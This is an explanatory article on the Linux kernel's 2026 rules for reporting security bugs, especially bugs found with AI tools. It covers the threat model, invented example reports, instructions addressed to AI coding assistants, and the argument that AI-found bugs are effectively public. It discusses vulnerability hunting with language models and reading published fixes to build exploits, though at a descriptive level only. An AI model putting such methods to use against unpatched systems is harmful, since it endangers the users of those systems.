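This test is narrower than the definition of a security bug. A flaw can break the kernel's promises and still be too hard to exploit, or affect too few people, to need the list. Someone who finds such a flaw without AI should normally keep it off the public lists and write to the maintainers. But if there are only one or two maintainers, the reporter must also copy the security list, so the test keeps out less email than its wording suggests. It probably helps more by making people reconsider before they call an ordinary bug a security bug.

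### What the kernel promises

To decide whether an attacker "should not have" some ability, a reporter needs to know what the kernel protects. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, the separate documentation file that Tarreau's May series added, describes this. It contains two main guarantees, which apply by default on common processors.

One is isolation between users, which lets an ordinary user protect their files, their programs' memory and activity, the messages between those programs, and their network communications from other ordinary users of the same machine.

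The other is protection by capabilities. Linux divides the powers of root, the traditional all-powerful Unix administrator, into separate permissions called capabilities. A program with CAP_NET_ADMIN may change the network configuration, one with CAP_SYS_PTRACE may observe other users' programs, and one with CAP_SYS_ADMIN may perform a very wide range of administrative tasks. A user without elevated capabilities must not be able to alter the kernel's memory or configuration, give anyone capabilities they don't already have, or make the machine crash or hang.

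A bug can therefore give an attacker a capability in the everyday sense without giving them a CAP_ permission. For example, a bug might let Alice read Bob's private files, which she should not be able to do, without changing her formal permissions.

Tarreau's original text named only CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the rule about altering the kernel. Read literally, it would have classed every legitimate use of CAP_SYS_MODULE, which lets its holder load code into the kernel, as a security bug. Corbet generalised the wording two days after he accepted the series, because many capabilities give that sort of power, according to the change log in the Linux kernel documentation (2026).

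User namespaces complicate this further. On many systems, an ordinary user can create one of these enclosed environments and hold every capability inside it. Those capabilities are not supposed to apply outside the namespace, so an action inside it violates the kernel's guarantees only if it gets around the limits the user has outside it.

The developers promise less about hardware. They assume that the processor and other parts meet their specifications. When a processor fails to isolate programs from each other, they usually try to reduce the damage, but they describe this as a best effort.

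The rules also distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses, which are bugs that become useful to an attacker only after another protection has been broken. This keeps the definition of a vulnerability manageable, since almost any bug might help an attacker who has already broken in. The drawback is that real attacks often combine several bugs, and the distinction does little for the users they harm.

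### What the developers exclude

The threat model also has a long list of problems that do not count as vulnerabilities, under eight headings.

| Excluded class | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | A crash in an end-of-life kernel, an experimental driver or a debugging feature |
| Excess initial privileges | Root crashes the machine by writing to a privileged device |
| Out of production use | An attack that needs billions of attempts, or a machine with tens of thousands of processors |
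| Hardening failures | A way around an extra layer of defence, with no demonstrated exploit |
| Random information leaks | A few leftover bytes of memory that the attacker cannot choose |
| Non-conforming devices and media | A maliciously crafted file-system image, or a fake USB device |
| Physical access | An attack that needs special hardware plugged into the machine |
| Functional and performance regressions | A problem that proper permissions and limits would prevent |

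Many of these exclusions cover problems that are somebody else's responsibility. Administrators must keep their kernels up to date and choose whom to trust, and companies that distribute modified kernels must deal with bugs in their own modifications. Other exclusions cover attacks that take too much effort for what the attacker gains. The document gives the example of an attacker who builds a fully working keyboard emulator to retrieve seven bytes of uninitialised memory.

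Developers still want reports of excluded bugs when the kernel could be improved, but they handle these reports as ordinary bugs. For example, leaks of kernel memory addresses do not count as vulnerabilities, but the document requires people to report and fix them.

Some exclusions have exceptions. Physical attacks count if the administrator has set up the machine with technology meant to stop them, such as an IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach. Hostile devices and storage media count if the documentation describes the driver as hardened against them.

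The text on devices has grown stricter since May. The heading in Tarreau's third draft covered only crafted file-system images, and the draft described such bugs as "generally" not security bugs. By November the heading covered every device or storage medium that violates its specification, and the word "generally" was gone. The new text also gives a clearer reason for the rule on images. Mounting a disk, which makes its contents available, is a privileged operation, so the administrator is responsible for what they mount. This reason is less convincing for a desktop that mounts USB sticks automatically, because the person who plugs one in has hardly made an administrator's decision. The developers could reply that whoever set up the desktop did make one.

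### Five invented bugs

Suppose that a researcher finds each of the following bugs without AI.

Suppose a researcher finds that any logged-in user can run a short program that reads other users' memory, and that it works every time on a default installation of a current kernel. The bug breaks the isolation between users, is easy to exploit and affects many people, so the researcher should report it to the maintainers and copy the security list.

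A user with CAP_NET_ADMIN can delete the machine's firewall rules through an obscure command that was never meant for that purpose. The user could already delete the rules in the usual way, so they gain nothing. The researcher should report this publicly as an ordinary bug.

A program can read three leftover bytes from the kernel's memory, but the bytes differ from run to run and the program cannot choose them. This is a random information leak, so the report also goes to the public lists, probably with a one-line fix.

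A bug that lets any user become root through the driver for a card last sold in the 1990s violates the kernel's security guarantees but threatens almost nobody. According to the guide, a file that has gone unchanged for more than a year and has a single maintainer probably has virtually no users left, and by November such bugs did not need to be reported privately. This is only a rule of thumb, since a short, widely used file can go a year without changes because it works.

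The borderline case is a bug that lets any user become root, but only if two operations overlap at a precise moment. On a busy server, an attack takes about six hours of continuous attempts. That is far fewer attempts than the "billions of trials" in the threat model, and the activity may go unnoticed on such a server, but few people would call the attack easy. The documents give no number of hours or attempts above which an attack stops being easy.

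In such cases, the Linux kernel documentation tells reporters to "err on the side of reporting privately", and says the team "would rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability". This makes sense because developers can later move a private report to a public list, but nobody can make a public email secret again. The documentation also warns that ordinary bugs do not move any faster on the security list and use up time that other reports need, so a reporter should have some real doubt before relying on this advice. The advice covers doubts about how serious a bug is, and does not override the separate rule that people must treat AI-found bugs as public.

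### Objections to the threat model

On 9 June 2026 Askar Safin replied to Tarreau's patch on the public kernel list and objected to the phrase "fair share" in the threat model, which opens by describing a kernel that lets local users get a fair share of the resources granted to them. The scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, could always be a little fairer. Safin argued that under this wording somebody might call an unfair scheduler a security bug and report it to the private list. Safin did not think Tarreau had meant this.

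The objection has some basis in the text. "Fair share" appears in the introduction and not in the list of guarantees, but the document later says that violating "the principles above" is a security breach. It doesn't make clear whether those principles include the ones in the introduction.

Kroah-Hartman replied that Safin should use his "best judgement" and that "this isn't a legal document". In the thread on Tarreau's patch, he called the threat model a starting point, meant to remove a huge number of reports that were obviously not about security bugs. Developers could judge unclear bugs case by case.

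Safin had raised several other points:

- The text on hardware could mean that people should openly report another flaw like Meltdown, which in 2018 allowed programs to read the kernel's memory. Kroah-Hartman answered that hardware bugs have their own reporting process.
- Most systems set no limit on how much memory or how many processes a user may have, so any user can exhaust the machine. Kroah-Hartman called this a problem for the distributions. The threat model already excluded problems that an administrator could prevent with proper limits.
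- Safin asked whether it is a security bug if an unprivileged program can crash the system. Kroah-Hartman answered "Yes."
- Safin also asked about a process that even a privileged program cannot kill. To Kroah-Hartman this sounded like a bug, and he said that developers could deal with it that way.

Safin also found that the text wrongly gave /proc/kmsg, which only root can read, as an example of a file that ordinary users may read. The later version names /dev/kmsg instead. It keeps the phrase about a fair share and the sentences on hardware and on resource exhaustion, although Kroah-Hartman had said he would gladly accept patches.

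His answer is reasonable for human readers, who are unlikely to mistake a slow program for an emergency. It works less well for the automated tools that Tarreau wanted to read the same document. If a tool reads the document too literally, maintainers get the kind of report that the threat model was supposed to prevent. A small change to one sentence would fix this.

Before the series was finished, people disagreed more substantially about USB devices. Someone had argued that hostile USB devices mattered only to Android, and that groups who wanted protection from them should send patches. On 2 May Demi Marie Obenour told Tarreau that they also mattered to Chrome OS and to users of USBGuard, a program that blocks unauthorised devices. She added that USB attacks are common in practice, and named Cellebrite, which sells tools for getting data out of locked phones.

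Obenour suggested sending USB reports to the Android and Chrome OS security teams, since they would fix the bugs much faster than the subsystem's main maintainers. She asked whether such groups could learn of vulnerabilities before the public did. This would conflict with the kernel security team's refusal to run an early-warning list, but her description of the threat was sound, because an attacker who steals a phone has physical access to it, and phones are among the most common Linux machines.

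Tarreau hoped the document would help distributions notice where they promised users more than the kernel guaranteed, and fill the gap with other software. The final text kept fake USB devices among the exclusions. Anyone who wants a particular driver to resist them has to get that driver documented as hardened.

Kroah-Hartman had always expected the list to grow. In an exchange with Tarreau on 28 April, he called this "a good thing" and acknowledged that he needed to write something about USB himself.

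At least one other subsystem has started on its own document. In July Mickaël Salaün proposed a threat model for Landlock, which lets programs restrict their own access to files and other resources. Salaün wrote that Landlock's developers had explained their threat model only in scattered emails and commit messages, so reporters had nowhere to check whether something was a bug, and invalid reports kept coming (quoted in a reply by Noack, 2026, in *landlock*). He wanted people to read the new section alongside the general threat model.

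### What every report must contain

Since April, all security reports, AI-assisted or not, have had to include the affected versions, a description of the problem, a reproducer and any special conditions.

The rule on versions later became stricter. An older edition of the guide required only a version range and a check against a recent kernel. By September, developers also refused reports that gave the version as "latest mainline", because that refers to different code every time Torvalds merges a change. Reporters must give an exact version or a commit ID, which identifies one particular state of the source code. Version numbers from distributions do not count, because distributions add their own changes and a maintainer cannot tell from the number which code the reporter ran.

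Besides traces, such as lines from the kernel's log, the description must explain why the reporter thinks the kernel is at fault. A program can crash for many reasons, and without that explanation a maintainer would first have to rule out other causes.

A reproducer has to trigger the bug and confirm that it happened. Without the confirmation, a developer who runs it and sees nothing unusual cannot tell whether the fix worked or the test failed. The reproducer should also run without a complicated set of other software.

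The conditions include configuration options, permissions, timing and any changes to the code. They often determine whether the report concerns a security bug.

### Extra demands on AI-assisted reports

Tarreau's May patch series added five demands on people who use AI. In his message with the patch, he wrote that reports typically meet the project's standards when the reporter has verified both the bug and the fix.

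Reports must be short and start with a clear summary and the critical details, so that triagers don't have to search for them. The guide recommends configuring the AI tool to write in a concise, "human-style" way.

Reports must also be in plain text. Kernel developers discuss them by quoting parts of an email and replying underneath, which Markdown makes harder. People are also more likely to open heavily formatted reports in special viewers, some of which are websites. Pasting a confidential report into a website gives its contents to whoever runs the site.

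The description of the impact must include only verifiable facts. The guide gives "This bug permits any user to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN" as an example of an acceptable claim, since a developer can test it. A list of possible consequences, such as stolen company data or a damaged reputation, gives no information about the bug. The guide recommends having the AI tool read the threat model before it assesses the impact.

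The reporter must get a reproducer from the AI tool and test it thoroughly. AI tools can often write one, so if the tool fails to, the reporter should seriously doubt that the bug exists.

Finally, the reporter should ask the tool for a fix and test that too. A fix is optional, though welcome, in other security reports. Tarreau asked more of AI users because many tools are "better at writing code than evaluating it", so a maintainer may learn more from the proposed fix than from the tool's opinion of the bug. The fix should include a "Fixes:" tag, a line naming the change that introduced the bug. If nobody can test the fix because testing requires rare hardware or a network protocol that is hardly used anymore, the bug probably doesn't count as a security bug under the guide.

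Most of these demands would improve any report, but people who write without AI are less likely to need them. An AI tool can produce ten pages of speculation in a minute, which would take a person hours. The demands shift some of the work back to the sender, who has to read, shorten and test what the tool produced. They may also exclude a beginner who has found a real bug with AI but cannot build a kernel to test the fix.

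### The same report, before and after

Here is an invented report on an invented networking module, as a careless user of an AI tool might send it.

```
Subject: CRITICAL kernel vulnerability!!!

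## Executive Summary
A **catastrophic** flaw in `examplenet` in the **latest mainline**
kernel could let attackers take over cloud providers, hospitals
and power plants.

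## Potential Impact
* **Remote code execution** (theoretical)
* **Container escape** (likely)
* **Loss of customer trust**

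## Recommendation
Add proper validation. See the 14-page analysis in report.pdf.
```

A reader can't tell from this report who can trigger the bug, what happens when they do, or which kernel version has it. An acceptable report might look like this:

```
Subject: examplenet: any local user can hang the machine

A locking error in examplenet lets any local user hang the machine.
The user needs no capabilities.

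File: net/examplenet/socket.c
Affected: v6.12 to v7.1-rc4 (both tested)
Conditions: CONFIG_EXAMPLENET=y, two or more processors
Trace: see the log lines at the end of this message
Reproducer: 40 lines of C, hung the machine in 10 runs out of 10
  (for maintainers only)
Fix: tested patch with a Fixes tag, no hang in 1,000 runs

I found this with an AI tool and ran the tests myself.
I can test other versions or patches.
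```

A developer can test the claim in the first sentence and compare it with the threat model, under which users without elevated capabilities must not be able to hang the machine. The other lines give details that a maintainer would otherwise have to request by email. This version omits the hospitals because the reporter tested nothing related to them. The rules for public and private material, which changed again in November, determine where the patch and the reproducer go.

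### Instructions for the AI tools themselves

By September 2026 the developers had added instructions addressed to the tools. The guide now tells reporters to make their assistant read the guide and the threat model before it starts. The assistant must also follow a procedure in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*:

1. Read the whole process documentation, rather than passages found by a keyword search.
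2. Note the commit ID, look for a bug and, unless the bug is trivial, try to write a reproducer. Stop if the bug turns out not to be real.
3. Write a fix, preferably in the same session, while the model still has its earlier reasoning available.
4. Build the fix and check that it works. Drop it and try another if it does not.
5. Commit the working fix with a detailed message, and identify the maintainers.
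6. Say plainly what it could not do, such as producing a reproducer or testing the fix.
7. Use the threat model to decide whether the bug is a vulnerability, and leave the result for the reporter to review.

The assistant "must never send anything itself". It also must not add a Signed-off-by tag, with which contributors certify their right to submit code, because only a human can legally do that. It adds an Assisted-by tag instead, so that developers know AI helped.

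For security reports, the assistant must prepare a plain-text email with the four mandatory items. At the top, it puts a temporary section with the recipients' addresses and a reminder to check the email program's settings, since some programs mangle plain text. The reporter deletes this section before sending the message. Listing the addresses may keep the reporter from sending a good report to the wrong list.

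The guide's main list still calls a reproducer absolutely necessary, but these instructions let the assistant give "the reproducer or its status", so it can say that it failed to produce one. Maintainers can then judge how much effort to spend on the report, though they may still ignore it if it has no reproducer.

The instructions also ask AI tools to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability, although Tarreau had written that many of them evaluate code less well than they write it. Human review is supposed to catch their mistakes, but drive-by reporters are the least able to do that review.

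Tools don't have to follow these instructions. They work only if the tool finds the documents by itself or the user tells it to read them, and sometimes neither will happen. But the instructions take the maintainers very little effort, and a tool that follows them can improve the reports of people who would never have read the guide.

### The November rules on attachments

Torvalds merged Tarreau's larger revision of the guide on 29 November 2026, according to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4*. The biggest of its 14 patches only moved paragraphs, and each of the others changed a single paragraph, so the guide changed less than it appears to have.

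The rules on attachments became stricter. Under the earlier guide, reporters were supposed to send plain text without attachments "where possible" and could not submit a reproducer only as a compiled program. The new guide bans archives, binaries and PDFs. If a reproducer is too large for the email body, the reporter may attach it as plain-text source files, which a developer can read before running anything.

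This also changes how people report file-system bugs. The old guide accepted a file-system image as a reproducer, but Rudra explained that the reporter now has to send a script that generates the image. This is more work for the reporter, who may have only an image produced by a testing tool.

Newcomers also have to send their first report on its own and wait until somebody confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. If they don't, they may get no reply. The rule lets someone whose tool has found 20 bugs correct a formatting mistake after one report instead of repeating it in all 20. However, the rule also delays the other 19 reports, and some of those bugs may be more serious than the first one.

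The revision also removed the security list's address from the networking developers' documentation and the general guide to submitting patches. Tarreau thought those references might explain why a fair number of reporters had clearly never read the rules, since they could have found the address without opening the reporting guide.

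## Why does the kernel treat a bug found with AI as public?

The kernel's developers expect that when one person finds a bug with AI, others will soon find it with similar tools, and that some of them may be attackers. If they are right, a private report mostly hides the bug from people who could help fix it. Torvalds, Tarreau and Kroah-Hartman developed this argument in emails between 6 and 8 May 2026, while drafting the rule.

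### The argument

None of them wrote it out in full, but together their statements contain these steps:

1. Many people can use the tools. Torvalds was writing about "more or less standard AI tools", as opposed to special hardware or the resources of a state, in the email of 6 May that Tarreau answered.
2. People who use the same tools find the same bugs. Tarreau replied that the number of duplicates had exploded, with up to three reports of one issue within two days.
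3. Some of those people may be attackers. If an AI tool has found a bug, Tarreau wrote on 8 May, it is "very likely that someone else might already be using it".
4. Privacy makes a bug harder to fix. Torvalds believes this of all bugs. Kroah-Hartman, in an email that Tarreau quoted, added that the normal public process works very well, especially when a report comes with a fix.
5. Privacy also makes duplication worse, because reporters cannot see one another's reports. Torvalds added this in his post of 17 May.

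Publishing a bug helps attackers who did not know about it, but it also shortens the time that users are exposed to attackers who did. Publishing is therefore better if enough attackers already know about the bug, or if public discussion produces a fix much sooner. In these emails, the developers offered some evidence that different people find the same bugs, but no figures for how much time public discussion saves.

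The experience of OpenStack, a cloud-computing project, gives some support to the claim that secrecy causes problems. On 28 April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates its vulnerability reports, started a thread on oss-security called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, in which he said he was tempted to give up embargoes for bugs found with language models. A day later, Stanley (2026) explained that handling so many reports in private was causing more accidents that broke embargoes early, and that a much larger group could help if the reports were public. For the time being, though, he decided only to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, which is much milder than the kernel's rule. In the same thread, Coopersmith (2026) wrote that the maintainers of three DNS servers, BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, seemed to agree with Stanley's original suggestion.

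Torvalds needed less persuading than most people because he already thought little of secrecy. In his email of 6 May, he called the usual case for private disclosure "mostly a fiction in the first place". *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) contrasts this attitude, common among Linux developers, with the more usual practice of giving a project up to about 90 days to fix a bug before telling anyone else. People who think embargoes have worked well will reasonably want stronger evidence before giving them up.

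### How often do people find the same bug?

In March, Tarreau estimated that the security list received five to ten reports a day. By early May, it was receiving about one duplicate a day. If both figures held at the same time, 10 to 20 percent of reports were duplicates.

Roughly 20 to 40 percent of reporters found a bug that someone else on the list also reported. That is about twice the share of reports that were duplicates, because the first person to report a bug counts too. If one of ten reports is a duplicate, for example, two of the ten reporters found the same bug. The share is slightly lower where three people reported the same bug.

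That is a lot, but it also means that most reporters were the only ones to report their bug. According to the guide, bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers", which is a stronger claim than Tarreau's own numbers support. *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* quotes Torvalds making an even stronger claim, that if you found a bug with AI, "100 other people also found it with AI".

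The count of duplicates leaves out many people who found a bug:

- attackers, and anyone else who found it and kept quiet
- people who wrote only to the maintainers or to a public list
- people who found it after the fix, whose reports the team would probably describe as "already fixed"

For these reasons the true share is probably higher, and the attackers matter most. But easy bugs probably produce most of the duplicates, so a subtle bug that gives an attacker control of the machine may be much less likely than the average bug to have a second finder. Tarreau's figure also comes from a single week, and he did not say how many of the duplicates involved AI.

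Tarreau's other evidence was a test in which he asked a language model running on his own hardware to look for one class of bug throughout the networking code. It found a bug that somebody had recently published. He said he had given the model no hint about that bug, but he had chosen the class of bug and the part of the kernel, which narrowed the search considerably. He did not say how many false alarms came with the real bug. The test shows that a modest model can repeat somebody else's discovery, but one success is little evidence of how often it would.

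Some people who report bugs found with AI think the problem is exaggerated. On 24 May a reporter posting as ROI AI (2026) told the oss-security thread that they had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack, and that Stanley had not called any of them invalid or a duplicate. The lack of duplicates would not be very surprising even if OpenStack had the same share of them as the kernel. With a 20 percent share, a dozen independent reports would include no duplicates about 7 percent of the time, and with a 10 percent share, about 28 percent.

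OpenStack made one of the same reporter's serious findings public, and the reporter wrote that they would not have reported it if they had known that would happen. A rule that makes reports public can drive away some of the people who send good ones, and the kernel's developers would never learn which bugs those people kept to themselves.

Older research found that people rarely discovered the same bug. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for undisclosed vulnerabilities. They estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7 percent of such vulnerabilities within a year. That year Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android, and estimated that someone else found 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. Tarreau's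 figures suggest a rediscovery rate of 20 to 40 percent within days. The comparison is loose because the three estimates cover different kinds of bugs, but a large rise is plausible when so many more people are searching.

AI is not the only reason people find the same bug at once. Dirty Frag is a pair of kernel bugs that together let an ordinary user become root. According to jefftk, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of them nine hours after Hyunwoo Kim did. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* dates the vulnerable code to January 2017, so the bug had gone unreported for nine years. Jefftk attributes such coincidences to the many groups now scanning software with AI. But a similar bug, Copy Fail, had just become public and shown everyone where to look, which may explain this coincidence equally well.

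### A small chance, multiplied by many searchers

Suppose n other people search the same code, and each has probability p of finding a particular bug. If their searches are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance for each searcher | 100 other searchers | 1,000 other searchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
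| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Torvalds's 100 people had all found the bug, while the 100 people in this table are only looking for it. If each has a one in a hundred chance of finding it, someone else probably finds it too, but if the chance is one in a thousand, probably nobody else does.

Tarreau's figures allow a rough check. With 100 other searchers, a 20 to 40 percent chance that at least one of them reports the same bug corresponds to a p of about 0.2 to 0.5 percent. This p is each person's chance of both finding and reporting the bug, so the chance of finding it must be higher.

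The formula assumes that searchers succeed independently of one another, which is false when they all use the same model and similar prompts. In an example with ten bugs, each searcher has a 10 percent chance of finding the one easy bug and no chance of finding the other nine. That averages 1 percent per bug, as in the top row of the table. A hundred searchers will almost certainly find the easy bug but never the others, so the chance that anyone finds a bug picked at random from the ten is about 10 percent, not the 63 percent the formula gives.

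The developers on the security list, however, see only bugs that somebody has found, not a random sample. In the example, a reported bug must be the easy one, so other people have almost certainly found it too. Tarreau made the same point without the arithmetic when he wrote that an issue found by a language model proves that a language model can find it. This is the best reason to treat AI-found bugs differently, though it assumes that other people have similar tools and use them in similar ways.

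### Do AI companies spread the bug themselves?

Kroah-Hartman had a separate reason for calling these bugs public. On 8 May he wrote that "all of the modern LLMs" feed their output back into the model, which makes the data "totally public". Even if they didn't, he added, outside companies were at least monitoring the output. He summarized the point as "Network LLMs are 'public'" in his slides, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*.

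Most AI companies opt their non-enterprise users into data collection for training by default, as Dahlman (2026) pointed out in the oss-security thread, but "all" is too strong. Stanley's colleagues had told him that some enterprise agreements promise that the model will not learn from a customer's prompts or its own answers, or that nothing it learns from one customer will reach another. He wasn't sure the companies could be trusted to do this correctly.

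The timing is a bigger problem for Kroah-Hartman's claim. Stanley's colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. Dahlman likewise noted that training takes far longer than the 14 days for which linux-distros will keep a bug secret. Training on what users type into chatbots therefore does not explain the duplicates that Tarreau saw within two days. More likely, people were giving similar models the same code.

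Kroah-Hartman's weaker claim, about monitoring, is more plausible, since an AI company's staff or systems may well see what its customers type. That is a good reason not to paste confidential reports into a commercial chatbot, but a bug does not become public because a few of the company's employees can see it. His slides advise running open models locally, which "keeps everything private".

His argument and Torvalds's lead to different rules. If the danger is that the AI company sees the bug, then a bug found with a local model is still private, but a bug found by hand is exposed once a maintainer asks a chatbot to help fix it. (Stanley said many OpenStack maintainers relied on AI so much that they resisted being told not to use it on embargoed bugs.) If the problem is instead that other people can repeat the search, it doesn't matter where the model runs. The kernel's rule covers every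 bug found with AI, including with a local model, and doesn't include bugs found by hand and shown to an AI only during the fix. It therefore follows Torvalds's reasoning, which is also better supported.

### Joshua Peisach's objections

Joshua Peisach challenged the rule on 8 May, in the thread under Tarreau's patch, after Kroah-Hartman had endorsed it. He accepted that in theory anyone could find such a bug, but argued that the same was true of any bug in open-source code. By that logic, he said, a bug was already known before anybody used AI.

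He still thought that publishing a bug was a bad idea because it alerts many people to a bug that few or none had known about. A model might have learned of the bug, but people still had to ask it the right question, so the bug remained "a needle in a haystack". He gave the example of Dirty Frag, where somebody put the details on GitHub and registered a website under the bug's name before there was a patch. He wrote that even without a malicious exploit, giving up the embargo drew more attention to the bug and created more opportunity to attack.

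Tarreau answered that attackers no longer needed the publicity, and asked Peisach to "please trust us". He cited the daily duplicates and his test with the local model. He rejected the comparison to a needle in a haystack, writing, "No, really not at all. Not since the last month at least." He wrote that current models could take in huge amounts of code and spot complex patterns, so nobody had to point them at a particular patch or file anymore.

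Tarreau also said that criminals had probably been using the Dirty Frag bug already, possibly for weeks or months, so they would learn little from an announcement. In his view, "script kiddies", who run exploits they couldn't write themselves, do the most damage, and withholding the reproducer slows them down.

Peisach's comparison with ordinary bugs leaves out how much less effort the search takes with AI. Finding a bug by reading the code by hand may take years of experience and weeks of work, so few people try. In the calculation above, AI raises both the number of searchers and each beginner's chance of success. A bug that was findable in theory can therefore become one that several people are likely to find.

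Peisach's point about publicity is harder to dismiss, because Tarreau's reply doesn't cover competent attackers who have not noticed a bug but could write an exploit once they read about it. They fall between the criminals who already have the bug and the script kiddies who need a finished exploit. The harm a public report does depends on how many of them there are and how fast they work, and neither man had figures. Peisach's worry was not just theoretical. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, reports that six Linux flaws became public in October 2026, one of them with a working root exploit and no merged fix. But the kernel's rule asks reporters to withhold exploits, so that case is better evidence for withholding them than against public bug reports.

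Finally, Peisach asked if the rule could at least be temporary, since a codebase contains only a finite number of bugs. Tarreau replied that the developers regularly update the document as circumstances change, so they didn't need to decide yet. But the rule has no end date, and nobody said what would lead the developers to drop it. The supply of bugs also isn't fixed, as rgmoore had pointed out. In November the developers kept the rule and expanded their reasoning. "Keeping it private would protect nobody", they wrote in a passage quoted by Pogorelec. According to Rudra, they also warned people who report bugs that others are probably already working on an exploit.

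### Bugs that few other people could find

Torvalds's reasoning was about standard tools, but the rule applies to bugs found with any AI tool. The guide's older exception covered only "widely available" scanning tools. On 8 May Tarreau added "or use of AI-based tools" after that exception, without limiting the addition to widely available ones. His new paragraph also covers anyone who "resorted to AI assistance to identify a bug", whichever model they used.

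The difference matters most for a restricted or unreleased model. Suppose an AI company lets 20 partners use a new model before its release, and each has a 1 percent chance of finding a particular bug that older models miss. If one partner finds it, the chance that at least one of the other 19 does too is about 17 percent. If none of the 20 is an attacker, a private report protects users until the model is released or an attacker gets an equally good one. The kernel's rule still requires the partner to treat the bug as public on the first day.

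Tarreau gave a possible answer a week before Torvalds proposed the rule. In the oss-security thread, Tarreau (2026) wrote that the searcher's determination matters rather than the model's strength, because a determined person can run a small model several times and help it dig further. In his view, bigger models only find bugs faster. If he is right, restricting access to a model gives defenders a short head start at most. His own test with a local model supports this claim for one bug. But the claim seems unlikely to hold for every bug, because some may require reasoning that a small model cannot do however often someone runs it.

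AI companies look for serious bugs in the kernel. In October, Anthropic said it had exploited a flaw in the kernel's TCP code to run commands as root on servers that use Multipath TCP, an extension that lets one connection use several network paths. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still lacked fixes, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). If only one company has a model that could find such a bug, reporting it publicly reveals a bug that attackers could not have found themselves.

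**A costly custom search** raises the same problem even when the model is available to everyone. Stanley's colleagues objected that public AI services are slow and expensive, so calling such a bug easy to find amounts to saying that anyone can find any bug with enough time and money. A user called bluca made a similar objection in reply to a post by Corbet, who had criticised Akrites, a project by the Linux Foundation and many companies to handle vulnerabilities confidentially. Corbet thought secrecy might only slow down the fixes, since bugs found by language models are not secret. Bluca argued that once the easy bugs are gone, access to even the best models is not enough, because somebody who knows the project has to write very good prompts and guide the model carefully.

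Tarreau's experience partly agrees with this. He told Torvalds that his argument was "only 99.9% true", because Tarreau had used such tools himself to find bugs that nobody had found otherwise. He wrote that how the user interacts with the tool matters a lot, and luck even more. The 99.9 percent was surely a figure of speech, since his count of duplicates doesn't come close to it. If bluca is right, the rule should become less accurate over time, because the remaining bugs will take more skill to find. If models improve faster than the easy bugs run out, it will become more accurate.

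Whether the rule covers **trivial use of AI** depends mostly on its wording. It should not apply to someone who finds a bug by reading the code and then asks a chatbot to correct the report's English, because that person has not used AI to identify the bug. The case is less clear for someone who asks a chatbot what a function does and then notices the bug. Read literally, the rule covers that person, although the AI may have contributed very little and another user would probably not find the same bug by asking the same question.

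The developers had good reasons to prefer a rule without exceptions, since reporters tend to overestimate how unusual their findings are. But the developers could exempt bugs found with restricted models without asking reporters to judge their own skill, because reporters know which model they used and whether the public can use it. An exception for costly searches would be much harder to write, because almost anyone could claim to have a special prompt.

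### A public fix also reveals the bug

Even when nobody else has found a bug, fixing it usually makes it public. Linux's source code is open, so anyone can read the changed lines and work out what was wrong. Torvalds, quoted in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, described a bug that developers had fixed the week before. Within three hours, a blog post had explained its implications.

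The same thing happened with Dirty Frag. Kim had privately told the security developers about the bugs, under an embargo until 12 May. Meanwhile, a fix for one of them went into the public networking code. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, said publicly that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail. A developer who goes by SiCk read the change, saw how to use the bug to become root, and published a working exploit on 7 May. The people who knew about the embargo then ended it five days early, before all the patches were ready. SiCk wrote in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026) that they had not known about the embargo and had worked only from the public change, and told iTnews that they had not used AI.

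AI should make this kind of reading faster and cheaper. Jefftk gave the same fix to Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-Thinking 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked each whether it looked like a security patch. All three answers were yes. With only the changed lines and no commit message, Gemini's answer was a definite yes, ChatGPT's was a probable yes, and Claude's was a probable no. Jefftk ran each test once and did not include any ordinary changes for comparison, so a model that labeled every patch a security patch would have done just as well. Models have also improved since May. The test suggests that an attacker could use a model to check every kernel change, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the attacker would get.

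Kroah-Hartman's slides, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, give a broader measure, the mean time to exploit:

| Year | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 32 days |
| 2024 | 5 days |
| 2026 | −7 days |

The slide doesn't cite a source or define the starting point, which is presumably the release of a fix. If so, the negative number means that attackers were on average using a bug a week before its fix came out. Averages like this normally include only exploited bugs, and a few that attackers had used secretly for months can lower the figure a lot, so it doesn't mean that attackers exploit a typical kernel bug before its fix. It also can't show that attackers are learning from the fixes, because the fixes didn't exist yet. If anything, the figure supports the developers' other claim, that attackers find many bugs themselves.

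The speed of this analysis weakens the case for any embargo, even on a bug found by hand. When the fix is in a public repository, an embargo hides only the explanation, which an expert or a model may reconstruct within hours. Keeping the fix private too protects users better, but then fewer people can test it.

Tarreau has responded in his own work by removing unneeded details from commit messages and publishing the fixes quickly. Yves-Alexis Perez objected on 15 May that this also hides security fixes from the people who package the software for others. They do not have time to examine every change in every project, and without a warning they miss some. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied in the oss-security thread that from the end of 2027 EU law will require projects to report their security fixes, and that packagers can then follow those reports. He conceded that the requirement was still 18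 months away.

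## What does a reporter publish, and what stays private?

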